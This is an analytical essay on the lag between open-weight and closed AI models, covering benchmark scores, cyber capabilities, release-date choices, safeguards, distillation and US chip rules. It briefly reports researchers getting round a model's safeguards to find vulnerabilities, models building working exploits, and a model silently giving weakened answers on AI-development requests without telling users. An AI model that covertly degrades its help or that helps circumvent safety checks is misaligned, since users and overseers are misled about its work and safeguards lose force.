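The seven-month lag is nearly twice Epoch's average for general ability, but the test is small. If each of the 60 photos counts equally, one photo accounts for 1.7 percentage points, or about ten days of progress at the average pace of 5.2 points a month. A model that scores around 45% on 60 independent questions has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way, or about two and a half months at that pace. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the photos come from only three pieces of furniture and a model that misunderstands one of them may get many related questions wrong. A lag of seven months is therefore hard to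 distinguish from one of five or nine, although a lag of two or three would be surprising.

### Cybersecurity

The evidence is better for cybersecurity, because several groups have tested the same open-weight models. In October 2026, Lee and Barry ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch's Cyber ECI. The best closed models had reached its score six to seven months earlier. The index presumably applies the general ECI's method to hacking tests.

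The six-to-seven-month lag depends on the date it is counted to. Mantell and Stewart summarised the result as a comparison with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests a lag counted to October, but Z.ai had published the weights in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company announced the model on 14 August and held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. If it kept to that plan, the lag at release was about seven weeks shorter, or roughly four and a half to five and a half months.

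The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the lag varies even within cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The other was a group of cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. The main range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

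On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On the main range it only matched Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model can also stall on a range because it lacks a particular hacking skill or can't keep a long plan going, and the number of steps completed doesn't show which. Still, the longer lag on ranges is what one would expect if open models are weaker at long tasks. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

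All these comparisons leave out price, and that omission favours the closed models. AISI estimated that one attempt at the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would help if failures were mostly bad luck, but much less if the model always got stuck at the same step.

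### The lag as a warning period

Defenders of computer systems can use the lag as a warning period. When a closed model gains a new hacking ability, its developer can restrict who uses it and watch for misuse. Defenders then have time to find and fix the flaws this ability would expose before an open-weight model gains it too. AISI calls this "preparation time".

Anthropic tried to use such a period to give defenders a head start. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. They argue that GLM-5.3 ended the head start because it can also build complete attacks without human help. On Z.ai's timetable, GLM-5.3's weights came out a little under five months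 after the Mythos announcement.

Estimates of how much time defenders can expect vary widely. In June 2026, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, estimated 8 to 12 months. Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, replied that it was about four. Naam's number matches the average Epoch had published for general ability in late May, while Mollick's is closer to the 8 to 10 months that *How far behind are open models?* found on private benchmarks. If Anthropic is right about GLM-5.3, the lag in that case was much closer to Naam's estimate, but one case isn't enough to predict the lag for the next ability.

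Defenders also need a forward measurement, but most published lags are measured backward. In July, an article by scaling01 put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, measured backward, but projected that Chinese models would need about 11 months (range 8.7 to 14.4) to equal Mythos Preview's estimated overall score. GLM-5.3 came out the following month. Both the projection and Anthropic's account could be right, because a model can match another at hacking long before matching it overall. A defender who relied on the overall projection would have planned for more than twice the time available.

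#### An average is not a minimum

If a security team needs six months to fix its systems and the average lag is six months, the team will be late half the time, assuming the lag is equally likely to be longer or shorter than average. The team needs a figure that the lag will rarely fall below, but there are too few cases to estimate one with any confidence.

AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. A team that planned on an eight-month lag, the middle of that range, would have been three or four months late in preparing for the skills tested by AISI's short tasks when DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 came out in 2026. Even a six-month estimate would have been too long. AISI warns that the newer lags don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

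Attackers can also choose the skill at which open models are best. If open models are three months behind at finding flaws in websites and nine months behind at taking over whole networks, the six-month average overstates the lag that matters to a website's owner.

#### When the warning begins

A developer may have a model for some time before announcing it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. GLM-5.3's weights were released about six months after that first access. The extra weeks were useful only to people who knew about the model. Everyone else was first warned on 7 April, when it was announced, and only the selected defenders could use Mythos Preview itself to look for flaws.

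The warning period can also end before the weights are public, if the developer sells access to the model first and its safeguards are weak. Z.ai's two-week delay gave defenders some notice of a specific model, but that is very little time to update systems that many organisations patch only every few months.

#### Scores and working attacks

A high score on a cybersecurity test doesn't necessarily mean that a model can attack real systems. The Cyber Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September tests whether models can find, reproduce and repair flaws in software, but not whether they can build a working attack. AISI's ranges involve attacks, but the simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. An open-weight model could match a closed one on either test and still fail against a well-defended company.

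Scores can also be too low. A model may be able to do a task but refuse it or be stopped by a safeguard, so Artificial Analysis marks safety blocks separately in its results. If a test counts these as ordinary failures, a closed model with strict safeguards will look less able than it is, and the measured lag will be too short.

The Firefox experiments provide direct evidence that GLM-5.3 can produce working attacks. The attacks relied on what *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) calls the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. Since the model started from published fixes, the result doesn't show that it could break into an arbitrary browser. But it could do real damage while still months behind the best closed models. Firefox users' safety depended on how quickly Mozilla delivered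 a fix, and a longer lag behind the next closed model would not have protected them.

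## Unreleased models and the choice of dates

Raschka ended his analysis with a caveat: "Labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models." He measured the lags between public release dates, which don't show when either developer first had a model that good.

The lag inside the companies can be longer or shorter than the public one, because developers on both sides wait before they release:

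internal lag = public lag + c − o

The internal lag is the public lag plus c minus o, where c is the number of days closed developers had a model at the level being compared before the public did, and o is the number of days the open-weight developer had one before publishing the weights. If the public lag is 64 days, the internal lag is 104 days when c is 60 and o is 20, and 24 days when c is 20 and o is 60.

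For Kimi K3.1 Pro, o is at least 12 days, because Moonshot was already selling access to the finished model. For its match, Claude Fable 5.1, c is more than zero, because Artificial Analysis tested the model before Anthropic released it. Neither company has published enough to work out the rest.

### When the count starts

OpenAI's o3 shows how large c can be. Epoch AI lists the model's publication date as 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and its release date as 16 April 2025. That gap of 117 days is longer than three of Raschka's five lags. Epoch AI uses the April date when it plots the frontier.

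The choice of date can more than double a model's lag. The Chinese company Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 on 25 July 2025, and the model scores 145.8 on the ECI. The first closed models to score higher were o3, at 147.3, and o4-mini, which OpenAI released together. By Raschka's rule, the Qwen model was 100 days behind. Counting from the announcement of o3 instead would make the lag 217 days.

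The longer figure assumes that o3 was already as good in December as it was in April. It may not have been, because OpenAI had almost four more months to work on it, and Epoch's score is for the April version. Switching every model to its publication date would also cause problems, because Epoch gives the November 2024 version of GPT-4o the date of the original GPT-4o, six months earlier, and gives Kimi K2.5 a date six days after its release.

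Amazon Ergo's match, Claude Fable 5, has an even longer private history. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic at first considered the model too dangerous to release. Until June, only selected defenders could use its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview. On 9 June Anthropic launched one new model under two names. The public got Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and the defenders got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic told the defenders to expect Mythos 5 to be "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases.

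Mythos Preview may therefore have been good enough to match Ergo's score of 323 months before Fable 5 came out, although it has no published Progress Index score. If it was, Ergo's lag at release could start from any of four dates:

| Start date | What happened | Ergo's lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview | 280 days |
| 7 April | Anthropic announced it and gave selected defenders access | 238 days |
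| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public | 175 days |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned after a suspension | 153 days |

Raschka used the third date, which is the right one for measuring public availability. The first two better reflect what Anthropic could do, but an internal comparison also requires the date Amazon finished Ergo, which Amazon hasn't disclosed.

### A model that disappeared for 19 days

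The fourth date exists because on 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that other public models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, as Bove confirmed in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

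Raschka's rule uses only the first day a closed model was publicly available, so it ignores the interruption. That seems reasonable here, since customers used Fable 5 in June and have been able to use it again since July. But if Anthropic had never restored it, the rule would still count Ergo's lag from 9 June, even though the public had the model for only three days. In that case, the next closed model to reach 323 would be a fairer match.

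A withdrawal has a greater effect on estimates that average the gap over days, as Epoch's did for early 2026. During the suspension, the best closed model still on sale was Claude Opus 4.8, which *Behold Mythos!* put four points below Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. Counting only the models available each day would have made the score gap four points smaller for 19 days, even if no open-weight model had improved.

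### When another model answers

Fable 5 also relies on an older model, Opus 4.8 at launch, to answer some requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request and switch to this fallback if the request appears to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs). Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with the fallback switched on and found that it was used in about 8% of the Intelligence Index's tasks, mostly scientific questions.

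The published score therefore partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance. If, hypothetically, Fable 5 alone would have solved 70% of those tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 50%, the fallback lowered the overall score by 1.6 percentage points (0.08 × 20). Even a small loss could matter near a step in the frontier. Fable 5 scored below 337, the score it needed to be Kimi K3.1 Pro's match. If it would have reached 337 without fallbacks, Kimi was 148 days behind what Anthropic had built, but still only 64 days behind what Anthropic let the public use.

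Testing Mythos 5 could settle this, because it is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. When it launched, there were no independent evaluations of it, only Anthropic's statement that its capabilities matched Fable 5's.

In some fields, the safeguards kept the public frontier from advancing, which an overall score doesn't show. Anthropic at first sent most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so an open-weight model that matched Opus 4.8 in those subjects also matched most of what the public could get from Fable 5.

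The product sold as Fable 5 has also changed since Artificial Analysis first tested it. To end the suspension, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, which could lower its scores. Anthropic later made the stronger Opus 5 the fallback for biology, which could raise them. Willison reported that Anthropic's policy at launch was to limit, without telling the user, Fable 5's help with developing leading language models. After an outcry, Anthropic promised to show users when this happened and to send these requests to Opus 4.8 as well. Until then, a tester whose task triggered this safeguard would have recorded a deliberately weakened answer as if it reflected the model's full ability.

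### When the count ends

The end date raises a similar problem for open-weight models. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro on 27 October 2026, eight days before its weights came out. If Kimi is counted as open-weight, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the best closed one on the Intelligence Index. Without Kimi, the gap was 26 points, and the leading open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, ranked below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

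The current lag changed just as abruptly. If Kimi K3 still held the open-weight record on the Progress Index on 3 November, the lag fell from 194 days that day to 64 the next. If another open-weight model had already overtaken K3, the drop was probably smaller. Customers of Moonshot's own service already had K3.1 Pro, so nothing improved for them on 4 November.

Announcements often blur the distinction between launching a model and releasing its weights. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) appeared on 18 July, nine days before anyone could download Kimi K3. A database that took its release dates from such announcements would record shorter lags for models launched this way. Raschka's date also has a weakness, because the developer may publish a different model from the one it offered as a service. Testers have to run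 the published weights to be sure the two match.

### What open-weight developers keep back

Open-weight developers may have stronger models than they publish. Moonshot also trained a version of K3.1 Pro without cutting the hacking data, and Constantin reports how the two versions compared on the company's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
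|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Moonshot's unreleased version beat DeepSeek's model, but the version it released did not. A measurement based on published weights would therefore understate how good Moonshot's own models were at hacking. The difference between the two versions is much smaller than the improvement since Kimi K3, though, so the cuts probably removed only a small part of what Moonshot had gained. Moonshot ran the test itself and had reasons to show both that its precautions worked and that they hadn't weakened the model much.

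Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3, by contrast, postponed the public's access to a finished model, so it added about two weeks to o.

### Proofs without scores

There is good evidence that developers of closed models had stronger unreleased models in 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported. On 2 December, the day before Raschka's post, Anthropic published an internal model's solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras described it in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). The cryptographic weaknesses that prompted Raschka's post also emerged while researchers were testing unreleased models.

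None of this can be converted into a number of days, because Raschka's rule needs a score on the same scale as the open-weight model's, and a proof doesn't provide one. A model might find a proof after thousands of attempts, with a lot of computing power, or because its developer built it for mathematics, so its score on a general index could be far above 368 or close to it. Epoch's data, for example, list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with a date of 8 May 2026 and no ECI score.

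Kimi K3.1 Pro's internal lag depends on when a private model first reached 337, so a score for today's best internal model would not be enough to calculate it. If Anthropic revealed that it had a model at 450, the first to pass 337 might have been an early version of Fable 5.1 or a model a year older. Developers would have to publish dated scores for their internal models, including those they never intended to release. They could do so after the information had lost most of its commercial value.

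### Equal scores at unequal cost

Even when the dates are clear, two models with the same score may differ in cost, because the scores come from the effort setting where each model does best. Artificial Analysis lets models that reason before answering write as much as their developers allow, and the last few points can be expensive. On the Intelligence Index in September, Fable 5.1 scored 65 at its second-highest effort setting, for $2.72 a task, and 66 at maximum effort, for $3.76, or 38% more. At its lowest setting it scored 58, less than Fable 5 scored at maximum effort.

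Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Kimi K3.1 Pro reached its level at a fifth of those prices. The cost per task may not fall by the same proportion, because models differ in how much output they produce. Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 because it produced about 1.7 times as much output, even though Anthropic had cut one of its prices and raised none.

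Costs differed even more on version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index. Among the ten highest-scoring models, the cost per task ranged from $0.96 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to $13.04 for Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points at $10.04 a task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27. For a buyer who could spend at most $2 a task, the closed frontier was therefore at least three points lower than the official one.

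Raschka's rule could account for this by counting only closed models that reached the open-weight model's score at the same cost per task or less. This condition could only remove matches, so each lag would stay the same or get shorter. Some open-weight models might have no match, which would mean they were the first to offer that level of ability at that price.

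## Chinese and American developers and the causes of the lag

On 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi, was 93 days behind the closed frontier and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind, so Raschka put the two "about 3 months apart". The exact difference, 84 days, is the time between the releases of the closed models they match, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, and doesn't depend on when Kimi and Ergo were released.

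### Three months or four weeks

Raschka's rule also allows a direct comparison of the two countries, by counting the days between the release of the first Chinese open-weight model that scored at least 323 and the release of Ergo's weights. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and its weights came out 27 days before Ergo's.

The 27-day figure holds only if no earlier Chinese model had reached 323. Raschka's numbers show that Kimi K3 had not. K3's 95-day lag means a closed model released on 23 April scored at least as high as K3. Ergo's match with Fable 5 means no closed model had reached 323 before 9 June, so the April model, and therefore K3, scored below 323.

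The evidence is less direct for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Both scored 32 on version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Ergo beat GLM-5.3 on 11 of 12 tests in the comparison Amazon published at Ergo's launch. That comparison omits DeepSeek's model, which scored 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science when Artificial Analysis ran the test. Ergo scored 21% in Amazon's own run. Both Chinese models therefore probably fall short of 323. If GLM-5.3 did reach it, the Chinese lead was about three months after all, because Z.ai published the model's weights around the end of August.

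The 84-day figure converts a difference in score into time, based on how quickly Anthropic's models improved across the same range of scores. The 27-day figure is how long people limited to American open-weight models waited for a level that a Chinese one already offered. If Amazon had published Ergo on 1 November, three days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights, Ergo would probably have been the first open-weight model from any country to reach 323, but on 3 December Raschka would still have found the two leaders 84 days apart.

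The longer figure is therefore better for judging how dated the best American option is, and the shorter one for judging how quickly American developers followed. Neither can be used to predict when an American open-weight model will reach 337, and by 3 December the wait for one to do so had lasted 29 days.

Even the order of the two models depends on the tests. Kimi beat Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks in Amazon's comparison. Ergo won all three of Amazon's internal tests, which use tasks drawn from Amazon's businesses and kept out of the training data. On the software engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. A developer's own tests, though, are likely to suit the work it built the model for.

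### How the lead passed from Meta to Chinese developers

SemiAnalysis considers Meta's Llama 2 70B the first open model to approach the frontier. A year later, Llama 3.1 405B gave Meta a clear lead among open developers, which lasted about five months. The table shows who led at various points, mostly according to general indexes of the time.

| Date | Leading open-weight model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
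| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek (China) |
| May 2025 | Updated DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) |
| January 2026 | GLM-4.7 | Z.ai (China) |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, tied | Moonshot and Xiaomi (China) |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) |
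| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) |

DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on the SemiAnalysis composite, close to GPT-4o's 95.5. Meta's next model, Llama 4 Maverick, failed to regain the lead, and the company began to reconsider its strategy. Mark Zuckerberg had published an essay titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that by April 2026 Meta had reportedly discussed dropping its largest open-weight model in favour of a closed one, and had then said it would "eventually" offer open versions of its next generation of models.

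Chinese developers were competing mainly with each other. Kimi K2 Thinking led the open models in November 2025 with 67 points on the Intelligence Index, ahead of MiniMax-M2 with 61, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025). At the end of April 2026, Artificial Analysis noted that the three leading open-weight models, from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, had all come out in the previous week.

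Before Ergo, the American open-weight models of 2026 were weaker. In Amazon's comparison, Inkling 2 Small, from the start-up Thinking Machines, scored 67.3 on DeepSWE, not far behind Ergo's 74.2. But on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 12.9 against Ergo's 46.2, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored zero. A comparison like Raschka's, if made in November, would therefore almost certainly have put the American leader further behind.

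### Two gaps that overlap

Most leading open-weight models are Chinese and most leading closed ones are American, so people often treat the gap between open and closed models as the gap between China and the United States. Artificial Analysis charts the two gaps separately on its trends page. Like Raschka, it also compares the two countries' open-weight models.

In *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*, gmays linked to an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That is twice the 3.5-month lag Epoch found between open and closed models from 2023 to October 2025. Much of the difference probably comes from the early years, when Meta kept open models fairly close to the frontier while Chinese developers were far behind. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) shows that the American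 lead fell from more than a year to less than three months by mid-2025.

By July 2026, Kimi K3 was both the best Chinese model and the best open-weight model, so scaling01's estimates of its lag apply to both groups. The lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index. The Chinese and open-weight lags could easily diverge again. If an American developer released an open-weight model as good as Fable 5.2, the open-weight lag would fall to zero, but Chinese models would be no closer to the frontier. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, open models would fall further behind while Chinese models kept pace.

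The lag between countries also varies by ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this with the release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But Moonshot published no hacking results for K3, so its scores are little evidence for or against Amodei's claim. Lee and Barry later found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which fits the low end of Amodei's range.

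### Less computing power

Raschka's data on the lag cannot identify its causes. His chart would look the same whether an open-weight developer had too few chips, was slow to copy a method, or finished its model early and waited to publish it. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence about how the developers work, much of which is secret.

Epoch AI considers computing power the biggest cause of the lag. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A developer with fewer chips can't train such large models or serve as many customers. It also can't test as many ideas, because AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments.

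The harder question is why open-weight models aren't further behind. Suppose that ability depended only on effective computing power, meaning raw power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and that it grew tenfold a year at the frontier. The lag would then be

lag in years = log₁₀(frontier's effective power ÷ follower's effective power)

If the frontier's effective computing power grew tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of that power would be a year behind. If the developer learned to get four times as much from each chip, the frontier's advantage would fall from 10 times to 2.5 times, and the lag would fall to just under five months. The growth rate is invented, but the calculation shows that lags of two to six months are compatible with a large shortage of chips if the follower can offset much of the shortage through efficiency.

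DeepSeek seems to have done this with R1. Epoch estimates that training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, compared with a "speculative guesstimate" of ten times as many for OpenAI's o1. Yet R1 was only 130 days behind by Raschka's measure.

An efficient method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If everyone's training becomes twice as efficient, a tenfold difference remains tenfold. Scarcity may push developers with few chips to take risks on cheaper methods, but Epoch doubts that they innovate more than the leaders overall. Good ideas need expensive experiments, and some help more at larger scale. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of chips, developed modern language models and reasoning models.

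Access to chips alone does not easily explain Ergo's lag. Amazon has a large cloud-computing business and faces no American export controls at home, but its model trailed the frontier by 175 days, compared with 64 for Moonshot's Kimi. Part of the reason may be that Amazon accepted a longer lag in exchange for a smaller, faster and cheaper model. Raschka's gallery lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters, a little over a third of Kimi's size, and Amazon promoted Ergo's speed and low cost. On Amazon's software-engineering test, Ergo took 14.3 minutes per task and Kimi took 21.7.

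### Copied methods and people who change jobs

Developers behind the frontier can use ideas that spread as researchers publish papers, talk to one another and change employers. They can also learn from a product that an approach works, even when its maker keeps the details secret. Epoch cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. After OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, several other developers released their own within months, some with several times less computing power.

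This explains why a lag can be short, but copying also takes time. Even a developer that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Z.ai and MiniMax still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy a known method. Closed developers also learn from open ones, because they can read everything that open developers publish and they hire from the same pool of researchers.

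Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too soon after Claude Fable 5.1 to be a simple copy of it. Moonshot was selling access to Kimi 52 days after Anthropic released Fable, which is too little time to work out what was new in Fable, train a model with three trillion parameters and test it. Moonshot must have done most of the work earlier, using its own ideas or what it had learned from older models.

### Distillation

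Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude by training their own models on its answers. Epoch finds distillation the most convincing explanation of how developers with few chips stay close to the frontier, because it helps the follower catch up without giving the leader a similar benefit.

Training a model on another model's output can save a lot of computing power. When DeepSeek trained models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on R1's output, they needed several times less initial training to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the saving was a hundredfold or more. Epoch regards such results as too dependent on the test and guesses that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold, which would cover much, but not all, of a tenfold gap.

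The amount of data needed is small. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude. But the student model has to be large enough to absorb what it is taught:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
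| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distilled models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than on other tasks. To produce a strong agent, a developer still needs to do its own reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

Scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the pace of progress. From about August to October 2025, the scores of Chinese developers on the Intelligence Index began to rise faster than those of American ones. Larger-scale distillation could explain this, but scaling01 doubted that it was good evidence, because catching up is easier than making new advances and developers can train for the skills the index tests. The analysis also covered the two Chinese companies that had improved fastest, which made a sudden acceleration more likely to appear.

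Distillation might also help explain why Chinese open-weight models are ahead of American ones. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital argues in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that distillation shortens the expensive last step from a strong model to one near the frontier. Sequoia attributes a meaningful share of the Chinese advantage to this, but also credits China's researchers, computing power and engineering. The argument is plausible, but testing it would require knowing how much each developer had distilled, and none has an incentive to say.

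### Choosing when to publish, and whether to

Closed developers can make the lag look shorter by holding models back. Scaling01 suggested that Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were withholding stronger models, partly due to legal uncertainty about releasing models with dangerous abilities. American developers also test for safety more thoroughly, which scaling01 thought could hide another month of their lead.

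Such delays are not new, however. SemiAnalysis notes that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. If Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview in mid-February, the public waited only 114 days for Fable 5. Withholding models can hide part of a lead, but it doesn't easily explain why the public lag would shrink.

The lag of open models also depends on which companies choose to release their weights. After DeepSeek published R1, the Chinese company Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models and released the weights of ERNIE 4.5. Alibaba has recently leaned toward keeping its models closed. A policy change at one leading company could shift the lag by months, even if no developer's technical ability changed.

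### The chip rule and the crackdown on distillation

Chinese developers have got around American limits on chip exports by renting computing power in other countries. A US rule against this took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements".

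According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

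Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing power would stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Moonshot set every open-weight record and each model still arrived 64 days behind the frontier, releasing every twelve months instead of six would raise the average current lag from about 155 days to about 246. The models would probably arrive further behind, since Moonshot would have less computing power to train them. But a complete loss of access is the worst case. The government may grant licences, and other developers publish models in the meantime.

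Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic have been making distillation harder. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, in November but delayed it. One of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to the American companies' increasingly effective safeguards. This is some of the most direct evidence that distillation mattered, but it comes from one anonymous person. The chip rule could push GLM-5.5's release into 2027. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4 instead. It has 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says it performs like a model three or four times its size.

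The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* presents the two measures as a joint threat to methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. Sequoia expects a more limited effect. It thinks distillation will become slower and more expensive but will continue, because each new American model is another possible teacher. In April, Epoch already thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, given American spending on data centres and China's difficulty making enough of its own chips.

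The rule could affect the gap between countries more than the gap between open and closed models. It restricts whom Nvidia can supply with chips and whom cloud companies such as Amazon can serve without a licence, but it leaves American developers largely free to train their own models. If it slows Moonshot and Z.ai enough, an American company may set the next record for open-weight models. The lag that Raschka measured could then stay about the same while China falls further behind.
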